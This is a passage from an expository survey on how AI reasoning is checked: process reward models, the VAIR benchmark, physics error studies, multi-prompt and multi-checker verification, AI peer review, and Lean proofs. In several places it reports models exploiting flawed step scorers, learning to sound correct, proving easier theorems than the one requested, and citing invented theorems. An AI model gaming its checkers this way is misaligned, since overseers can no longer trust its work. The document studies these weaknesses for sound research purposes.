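Continuations worked well on easy problems, perhaps because a model that can reliably finish a problem will usually fail only if the previous step was wrong. On the hardest problems, the model trained on continuations located the fewest errors and rejected nearly half of the sound solutions.

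When the same three models each chose the best of eight solutions, the order reversed. The model trained on continuations picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, the one trained on the AI judge's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on people's labels 64.9%. These differences are small, and majority voting did better than all three, at 66.2%. Still, a checker can evidently be worse at finding errors but no worse at choosing final answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests they had partly become outcome checkers.

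To fix this, they kept only solutions for which continuations and the AI judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting model did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Farquhar and colleagues rule out labels based on continuations altogether. When a step's score depends on whether a fixed model succeeds, training can reward steps that help that model cheat, as their loan experiment illustrates.

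### Whether training needs step labels

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. This is surprising because an outcome gives only one piece of information about a whole solution, so one would expect models to learn faster from step labels.

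The idea resembles working out prices from shopping receipts that list the items and the total. One receipt isn't enough, but thousands of receipts with overlapping items may be. Similarly, a learner can look for step scores that add up to the observed totals. If it then uses those scores to estimate how well a new model will do, its error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

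H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. R is a set of possible scoring rules that must include the true one. C measures coverage, and is large if the new model often takes steps that are rare in the data. The guarantee is "polynomial" because the data it requires grows as a power of H rather than exponentially. That power is 3, so ten times as many steps can require a thousand times as many solutions.

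The coverage condition is hard for language models to meet. If a step's situation includes all the text before it, two solutions share a situation only if they are identical up to that point, so few solutions overlap enough to compare. Learning from step labels also needs coverage, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantee is less useful in practice.

A more important limit for checking explanations is that the theorem defines the outcome as the sum of the true step scores, so a bad step lowers the total. But an answer key gives full marks to 16/64 = 1/4 however the model got there, and no amount of such data can reveal an error that never affects the score. The theorem is good evidence that step labels may be unnecessary for learning to get high scores, but it doesn't show that checking answers leads to sound reasoning.

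Jia and colleagues also proved that scoring a step by the chance of success after it, as labels like those in *Math-Shepherd* do, can lead to worse training than scoring it by the change in that chance. The first method scores a step that leaves the chance at 90% above one that raises it from 40% to 80%, even though only the latter improved the chance of success.

### Why DeepSeek did without step scores

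Practical experience was consistent with the theorem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it only for correct answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. It's hard to define a step in general reasoning. It's also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training will learn to exploit the scorer, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek still considered step scores good for choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, and wrote that its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

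But even for choosing among solutions, the benefit seemed to shrink as models improved. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that separate process reward models gave little or no benefit to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and sometimes did worse than majority voting.

Longer reasoning may be part of the explanation. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will flag at least one step in 39% of sound 50-step solutions. Reasoning models also try ideas, correct mistakes and start again. Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule counts everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, so a trace with a major mistake that is later corrected would still fail.

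### Step scores in 2026

Researchers still use process reward models, but they now often combine step scores with a check on the answer, or use the scores to locate a mistake. *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses step scores to find the faulty step in a failed solution and build better training examples. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that rewards good reasoning about code only if the final program is correct. This limits what a model can gain from reasoning that merely looks good, though a correct program with flawed but convincing reasoning could still earn the full reward. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) ties each item in a scoring rubric to a particular step.

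*VeriGate* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's warning that models exploit flaws in step scores, and calls relying on them as the main reward "problematic". A similar problem arises without training when a search generates many possible steps and always takes the one with the highest score, because it tends to find steps that the scorer overrates. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that such a search can choose a dead end even when a good step is available. It proposes treating each score as uncertain and preferring steps that would still look good if the score were somewhat wrong, which improved results by 17–35% on average.

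Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* that getting reliable labels is still the main obstacle. They took labels from inside the model that wrote the solution. Some models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word or part of a word. They scored a step higher if the router strongly favoured the experts it picked and did so consistently throughout the step. A process reward model trained on these scores beat the best rival by about 1.5 percentage points on average when it chose which step a model should redo. The models it guided were small and fairly old. The scores also measure something like confidence, so they seem unlikely to reveal a mistake the model makes confidently.

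### Checks during reasoning

A program can check some steps without labels. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, checked a model's algebra while the model was still writing. Their program picks out equations as they appear and tests them by substituting numbers. If the model writes (x + 3)² = x² + 9, setting x = 1 gives 16 on the left and 10 on the right, so the equation fails. The program then deletes anything the model wrote after that step, adds a note that the two sides don't match, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per problem.

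| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote only 6–7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers in which the program found an error and barely changed in the rest, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the improvement. For the largest model, most of the gain came from problems it had previously solved on only some attempts.

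An answer can be right even if one of its equations fails the check. Without interruptions, the program would have flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, but only 37.6% were wrong, so at least 15% of all its answers were flagged and right. Some of these probably contained slips that the model later corrected, and others may have been false alarms. The program is designed to skip equations that are meant to hold only for certain values, but its rules would apparently not skip x² = 4x, a valid equation to solve that fails at x = 1.

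The program also checks each equation without using the problem or the previous steps. It would pass "16/64 = 1/4, because the sixes cancel", since the equation is true. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a misread question, a bad strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise.

### What step checking misses

People and trained models can look for more than false equations, but they can still approve every step of a bad argument. For example, an attempted proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n might start by assuming that n is even, so that n = 2k for some whole number k. Then n² + n = 4k² + 2k, which is even. Each line is correct, but the proof doesn't cover odd numbers. A checker will notice the gap if it compares the last line with the original claim, but not if it only checks whether each line follows from those before it, because the missing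 case isn't a step.

Jumps between steps cause similar trouble. A checker that tests only whether each line is true will accept the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found. To catch a jump, it has to test whether the earlier lines justify it, which takes more work and requires deciding how much a writer may leave out.

Other faults are visible only in the solution as a whole. In the MONA coding experiment, every test could be valid while the set was far too easy. In the loan experiment, the rewritten application never mentioned nationality and the decision used only the rewritten text, so both steps seemed to follow the rules. The problem was the information passed between them. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. Larger steps show more of the structure but are harder to judge, and treating the whole solution as one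 step is the same as checking it by reading.

A process reward model also learns its labellers' mistakes. A false step that looks plausible to the labeller enters the training data as correct, and collecting more labels from similar people won't fix this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Training a model on human approval of whole answers carries the same danger.

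Even labellers working under good conditions often disagree. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labelled solutions because the annotators were unreliable or the problems ambiguous. For their model with the lowest rate of reasoning errors, 3.4%, at least one annotator found a mistake in 6.8% of the solutions, but the two annotators never found a mistake in the same solution. They were checking grade-school problems and had a reference solution. Someone checking a new argument has no reference solution and will probably find it harder to tell a false step from an unfamiliar one.

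## AI models as checkers of reasoning

A general-purpose language model can read a whole explanation, as a person does, and write down what is wrong with it. It doesn't get tired, and it can solve many problems that most human readers can't. The newest models catch more flaws than ordinary readers, but they are much worse at finding flaws when the final answer is right.

### Planted flaws behind right answers

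*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) presents VAIR, a collection of 1,001 mathematics solutions whose name stands for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". Sun, Yeo and colleagues took correct worked solutions to grade-school and competition problems, then damaged the reasoning in one of four ways while keeping the final answer.

| Flaw | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Missing premise | Delete a fact from the question, so that the solution uses a number that appears from nowhere |
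| Missing step | Delete an essential step from the solution |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order |
| Circular reasoning | Have an AI model assert the answer in learned language without deriving it |

Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching a flaw. The instructions called for strict grading of the reasoning and included examples of a solution in scrambled order, which earned 1, and a solution that relied on invented facts, which earned 0.

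Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself and gave full marks to at least 90.5% of undamaged solutions. Each also caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but far fewer of those that ended in the right answer.

| Checker | Flawed solutions caught when the answer was right |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
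| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People (grade-school problems only) | 74.5% |

The other four models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored between o1 and Claude Fable 5.

The researchers recruited 195 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same scale and examples as the models. They earned $10 plus ten cents for each correct response, and typically took 38 minutes.

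People solved 80.8% of the problems and gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions. They caught 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers, a drop of about six percentage points. The drop was at least 72 points for o1 and at least 14 for Claude Fable 5.

People's balanced accuracy on solutions with right answers was 78.8%. From the reported ranges, GPT-5's was at most 74% and Claude Fable 5's was at least 87%. The best models therefore did better than people, even though people saw only grade-school problems and the models' scores also cover competition problems, on which the models did worse.

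Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution gives 40 miles remaining after the first stop and then 25 miles between stops, leaving out the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 gave it full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction mentally, and many teachers would agree. All the models did poorly on missing steps, and people's accuracy on them was close to chance, so part of the low score may reflect disagreement about how much a writer can leave out.

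GPT-6 Astra's grading of a circular solution is harder to judge. The problem asks how many trucks Jeff has if he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gives 20 as the answer. Astra gave it full marks, partly by crediting the student with an equation that isn't in the solution. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, since the solution never derives 20. But the solution does show that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is enough to check the answer.

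### Solving the problem instead of reading the solution

Sun and colleagues think models often solve the problem themselves, see that their answer matches and then check the reasoning less strictly. They had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the checkers' written reasoning. On flawed solutions with right answers, the checkers often solved the problem independently, then either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and invented a reason to accept it. Such invented reasons largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

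This evidence is limited because Haiku's classifications matched human ones only about three quarters of the time, and for many of the commercial models it had access only to summaries of the reasoning. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the models reached their answers.

The researchers therefore tested four open models by taking flawed solutions that each model had accepted and raising the final answer by one. This reversed 50.5% to 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Changing the model's internal activity at the answer, without changing the text, had a similar effect. The answer clearly influences the verdict, but the experiment doesn't show how often a right answer hides an earlier flaw, because a careful checker should also reject a solution whose last line no longer follows from its working.

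Models that score individual steps had a similar weakness. One process reward model from Zhang and colleagues caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those with right answers, and only 49% of those with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suggest that the scorer may give too little weight to earlier steps. They also suspect that labels based on continuations contribute to the problem, because a strong model can often continue correctly from a solution with a gap in it.

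### Natural mistakes in physics

Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes models make on their own. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, and 65% of the answers were right.

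For each solution, the researchers recorded whether the answer was right and which step, if any, first stated something false. They didn't count abandoned approaches as errors, but they did count false statements, even ones the model later corrected. They also didn't count omitted derivations as errors, so this study leaves out much of what made VAIR difficult.

Experts also found it hard to identify the first false step. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed on whether a solution contained an error 85.9% of the time, but on the exact step only 43.4% of the time. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 solutions, and two AI models labelled all 237 after debating them. On solutions labelled by both the physicists and the models, the two sources agreed on whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time. The lead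 author settled disagreements without seeing which source had proposed each label.

In the final labels, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer and at least one error. Those 24 are 15.6% of the solutions with right answers, but most of their errors did not weaken the argument for the answer.

| Type of error behind a right answer | Solutions |
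|---|---|
| In an abandoned approach, or corrected before the end | 8 |
| In a side remark that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| A slip in arithmetic or algebra that didn't change the answer | 7 |
| In the argument that was supposed to support the answer | 2 |

One of the last two concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question asked which group of quantities the mute changes, and whether the last quantity in the group goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but it argued that an amplitude would decrease. The last quantity was actually a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass.

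Only 1.3% of the right answers therefore had a broken argument, which is reassuring for someone who just wants the answer. But some of the other 22 would also mislead a student using the solutions to learn physics. Neither percentage is precise, because there were so few cases and the lead author settled 16 of the 24 labels.

The answer keys also had errors. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions closely and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the keys for the questions they kept.

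### Telling the checker the answer

Eight AI checkers then looked for the first false step in each solution. Without a reference answer, they averaged 63.7% balanced accuracy. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 84.4%. It caught 72.6% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 3.9% of correct ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97.2% of flawed solutions but scored only 52.5%, because it flagged nearly every solution.

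Showing the checkers one step at a time slightly lowered their average balanced accuracy, to 61.4%. One objection was enough to flag a solution, so long solutions were more likely to be flagged by mistake.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the checkers the reference answer, told them it was known to be correct, and warned them that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning. The last row of the table shows what a simple program would score if it compared only the final answers.

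| Method of checking | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | First false step located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI checkers without the answer | 61.9% | 34.5% | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| AI checkers with the answer | 83.6% | 24.3% | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Comparing answers only | 77.6% | 0% | 88.8% | 0% |

The program flags all 83 solutions with wrong answers and no others, so it catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raises no false alarms. It scores higher than the average AI checker, and even higher than Claude Fable 5 when that model isn't given the answer, but it can't detect errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

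A reference answer inflates a checker's apparent skill because most flawed solutions in a typical test end in a wrong answer, and the checker can flag those by comparing the final answer with the reference. The gain from the reference answer came almost entirely from such cases, where the average hit rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the hit rate fell by 8.3 points, a change small enough to be chance. Among all solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the reference answer and 59.7% with it.

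A checker is most useful when nobody knows the answer yet, so its score when it isn't given the answer better indicates how it will perform. Scores for locating the first false step are low partly because that step is hard to define. On the 19 flawed solutions where the physicists and the AI models chose the same step as the final label, the checkers located it 38.2% of the time without the answer and 63.2% with it.

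### Swapping the certified answer

Solutions with wrong answers might differ from those with right answers in other ways, so the researchers ran another experiment that left the solutions unchanged. They told seven of the checkers that the wrong answers in 82 flawed solutions were known to be correct. Unlike the VAIR study's edit to the final answer, this added no new flaw to the text.

The share of these solutions that the checkers flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. The share also fell for strong checkers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions when it had no answer but only 19.2% after the swap, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 84.1% to 26.8%.

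In 177 cases, one of these checkers had already identified the exact step containing the mistake when working without an answer. When the same checker later received the false answer, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with only 2 when it received the true answer.

The reverse experiment used 50 sound solutions. When the checkers were told that a different, wrong answer was correct, the share of solutions they flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new false alarms, they flagged a step in the middle of the solution rather than its conclusion, so they rejected reasoning they had accepted when the solution's answer matched the one they were given.

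A checker that learns that an answer is right should become less suspicious of the solution. In this collection, 107 of the 237 solutions (45%) contain an error, compared with 24 of the 154 with right answers (16%). But a right answer isn't a good reason to withdraw an objection to a specific false step. Many of the reference answers were also faulty. If a model reproduces a mistake in the answer key, a checker that trusts the key will tend to approve the reasoning behind it.

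### Asking in several ways

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested two leading commercial models and four smaller open ones on AI-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a prompt that required strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3 percentage points, because the model then rejected many sound proofs.

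The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty argument and approved it. Other times they supplied a missing argument themselves and didn't count the gap as an error, much as DeepSeek R1 did with Henry's bike trip.

Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for prompts that would prevent these failures. One prompt uses the model's habit of filling gaps by asking it to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repairs. Another asks the model to look for a small counterexample to every lemma. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, found 137 of 140 errors using 12 prompts together, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt. An AI model had located those errors beforehand with the help of reference solutions, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its descriptions.

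Rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts produced an objection would reject many sound proofs, since some prompts had false-alarm rates as high as 37.3%. The researchers therefore searched for a second set of prompts that balanced rejecting sound proofs against accepting flawed ones. The final method makes 12 calls to the model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it.

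On one of the three collections of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The model also became more consistent, reaching the same verdict across three runs of the whole procedure for 92.0% of the proofs, up from 76.8% with a single prompt. The researchers had tuned the prompts on GPT-OSS-120B, so the improvement in other models suggests that the prompts address weaknesses the models share. Even with this method, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of flawed proofs in the main collection and rejected 14% of sound ones.

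Combining all the instructions in one long prompt gave about the same accuracy as the ordinary prompt, so the separate calls seem to matter. This is perhaps because each makes the model concentrate on a particular kind of flaw.

### Training a checker

Developers can also train a model to judge proofs. This requires many flawed proofs with reliable labels, which take experts a long time to produce. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several AI models write proofs in different styles, some by filling in steps the researchers had removed from a correct proof. Three AI models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept it only if all five agreed.

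People checked samples from each batch and discarded any batch in which they disagreed with the AI verdicts too often. They accepted 18 of 30 batches, and in those 18, human and AI verdicts agreed 94.3% of the time on average. The training set had 20,904 items, including some human-written proofs and other examples that were added.

On a separate set of 238 proofs that people had labelled, training raised the largest model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% and the smallest model's from 71.6% to 76.8%. Yang and colleagues also report how many flawed proofs the smallest model caught, by type of error. Those figures imply that training raised the share of flawed proofs it caught from about 44% to 57%, while the share of sound proofs it wrongly rejected stayed near 10%. After training, it still accepted more than two in five flawed proofs.

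The writing style of the proofs also affected the same model's accuracy. It scored 68.5% when the researchers rewrote the test proofs in the style of a textbook, but only 58.2% when they used the style of an online forum. The untrained version scored 56.7% on the forum-style proofs, so most of the benefit of training disappeared there.

The training method itself is outcome-based, and because there are only two possible verdicts, a checker will often get its reward by luck. Yang and colleagues found that this could reinforce rambling or broken analyses, so they added another model to withhold the reward in those cases. Because that model looked for repetition and unsupported conclusions but did not check the mathematics, a trained checker could still learn to reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

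### Separating the checker from the author

The simplest arrangement is to ask a model to check its own work in the same conversation. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system for proving research-level theorems and report in *QED* that a model checking itself this way tended to approve its own arguments, errors included. Starting a new conversation with the same model helped less than they had hoped, since it still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. They don't give error rates for either arrangement.

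In the finished system, the checker receives only the problem and the proof, without the author's notes or earlier attempts. One stage compares the problem statement word by word with the original, because models sometimes prove an easier theorem than the one requested. This stage also looks up citations to catch invented theorems that even experts can't detect by reading. A later stage checks the logic step by step.

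With GPT-5.5 as both author and checker, in separate sessions, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. This is a good result for research-level proofs, and it suggests that using the same model in both roles doesn't necessarily make the check unreliable. But with only 17 accepted proofs, the error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, so the checker could have achieved this record by being very strict and rejecting most of the good proofs.

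### Adding more checkers

If one checker misses many flaws, it seems natural to use several. Suppose that each catches a share h of flaws, that the checkers make their mistakes independently, and that one objection is enough to flag an explanation. The chance that k checkers all miss a given flaw is

(1 − h)ᵏ

If three checkers each catch a share h = 0.6 of flaws and err independently, together they would miss only 0.4³ = 6.4% of flaws. But false alarms also accumulate. If each of k such checkers wrongly flags a share f of sound explanations, at least one checker will flag a share 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ of those explanations.

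The formula fails if the checkers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each checker catches 60% of flaws overall, but none of them can detect a particular 30%, perhaps because they learned the same misconception from similar training data. Adding more checkers like these will never uncover that 30%.

| Number of checkers | Flaws missed, independent mistakes | Flaws missed, 30% invisible to all | False alarms, if f = 0.2 and independent |
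|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% | 36% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 30.0% | 67.2% |

This can happen even if no flaw is completely invisible. If some flaws are harder than others for every checker to catch, several checkers together will miss more than the formula predicts, because the hard flaws are the ones that get past all of them.

Voting can reduce both misses and false alarms, but it also depends on independence. With the same h and f, Naik and colleagues' rule of accepting a proof on eight votes out of 12 would catch 94% of flaws with a 7% false-alarm rate if the votes were independent. Real votes are far from independent. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse than using varied prompts, even when the researchers chose its most favourable voting threshold after seeing the results. They attribute this to the 12 votes being highly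 correlated.

Running a checker several times can still help when it misses things by chance. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B three times on solutions to olympiad problems and had the three runs debate their findings. The best single run scored 69.3 and the group scored 82.3, on a scale that combines the share of faulty steps found with the share of sound steps passed. A panel of five different open models scored 80.8, so a large improvement didn't require different models.

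The gain came mainly from finding more errors. Pooling everything the runs found gave most of the benefit, while a majority vote did much worse because the runs rarely flagged exactly the same step. Using three runs of a weaker model raised its score by a similar amount, but only to 72.5. Running a model several times recovers errors it misses by chance, but can't be expected to reveal errors it never recognises.

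### AI and human reviewers of the same papers

Different AI models may also be more alike than people are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, could read each paper's data files and code. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms.

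The researchers paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers and 5% for an AI and a human. Another AI model judged which criticisms matched, and the researchers corrected for its error rate.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions. The AI reviewers all had the same prompt and could make at most five criticisms each, so they probably concentrated on the most obvious problems. Human reviewers had no limit and made 8.8 criticisms on average. Longer lists contain more minor points, which are less likely to match.

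On average, one AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made. Three AI reviewers would together have raised 61% (1 − 0.731³) if they were independent, but they raised 46.3%, about as many as two independent reviewers would. These figures cover only criticisms that people had made, and nobody knows how many flaws in the papers were missed by all the reviewers, human and AI.

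The AI reviewers were good at work that people often skip, such as comparing a paper's equations with its code. Between 82% and 86% of their criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the lowest-rated. A common mistake was claiming that something was missing when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

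Combining people and AI looks more promising than adding more AI reviewers. 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had not been raised by any human reviewer, and the scientists judged 81.8% of those correct. Kim and colleagues estimate that replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer would barely reduce the variety of criticisms, but that replacing all three would lose more than half of the specific points the human reviewers had made.

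## Proofs checked by computer

A person or an AI model that judges steps one by one will misjudge some of them. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can apply fixed rules of logic instead. The author gives it a theorem and a proof, both written in a precise formal language. The proof assistant tests every inference and accepts the proof only if each one follows the rules. This is process-based checking in which nobody has to read the steps.

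In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions that any new proof can use.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type (a description of a kind of object), and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean confirms that every function in it receives inputs of the types it requires, and that the proof's own type is the statement to be proved.

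In the earlier example, a model solved x² = 4x by dividing both sides by x and so lost the solution x = 0. A human reader can overlook the missing case. In Lean, Mathlib's cancellation rule requires a proof that a is not 0 and a proof that ab = ac before it returns a proof that b = c. If the model supplies only the second proof, it hasn't proved that x = 4, and Lean reports an error.

Authors rarely write out every inference. They use tactics, commands that search for the missing steps, and an AI model may write the whole file. Neither the tactics nor the model has to be reliable, because a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks what they produce. A mistake outside the kernel should lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

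The rules themselves could in principle be inconsistent, meaning that they allow a proof of a contradiction. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory stays consistent when one assumes that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. Set theorists have worked with such assumptions for about a century without finding a contradiction.

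If its rules are sound and it has no bugs, the kernel rejects every invalid formal proof. It also rejects many good arguments. People and AI checkers disagreed about whether Henry's missing subtraction was a flaw, but the kernel doesn't allow for steps that a colleague would fill in, so a rejected proof may just be incomplete. The kernel checks only the formal proof, so if an AI system writes an ordinary paper to go with it, the paper may still contain mistakes.

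### Reading the statement

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years formalising mathematics in Lean, set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. He asks whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles (meaning that Lean can process it without errors), whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Tools can check the last three, but a person has to check the first by reading the formal statement.

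Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that amounts to the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed.

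This mistake would soon be noticed, since no proof of the false version would compile. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author had written n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, the kernel would accept a proof of a single case that mathematicians settled centuries ago. An and colleagues found that models sometimes prove an easier theorem than the one requested, and a kernel can't detect this. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

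Checking a statement is often easy for someone who knows the subject. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI models had formalised his research papers correctly. He describes himself as probably the worst student in the class, but he was checking his own theorems and already knew exactly what they should state.

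Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. In 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines affect what the statement means. They define, among other things, the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

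Buzzard considers the existence of the proof to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list, so if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to let in extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove and the kernel would accept the result.

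A statement can be long even when no proof exists. Buzzard mentions that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

### The OpenAI release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by its models. According to the company, as reported in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the models worked an average of three hours on each result. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

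The presence of Lean code in the collection doesn't always mean that a paper's main theorem has passed a formal check, though someone browsing could easily think so. Of the 290 theorems that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (290 is 40% of 722, so his two counts may use slightly different definitions.) One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code instead proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and it seems to Buzzard that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete.

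In these cases the kernel may have checked the proof correctly, and the error would be in what a reader infers from the result. Finding the error takes little work, because the reader only has to compare one formal statement with one sentence of the paper.

OpenAI's papers are still weak evidence on whether Lean code makes a paper safer. Three have been withdrawn over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But 55% of the papers have no Lean code, so even if retractions had nothing to do with Lean, all three would come from that group about 17% of the time (0.55³). If the three share the same mistake, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. As of mid-November, nobody had checked many of the papers with code against all four questions, although Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

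### Compiling and comparing

People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, says that formalising the proof took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

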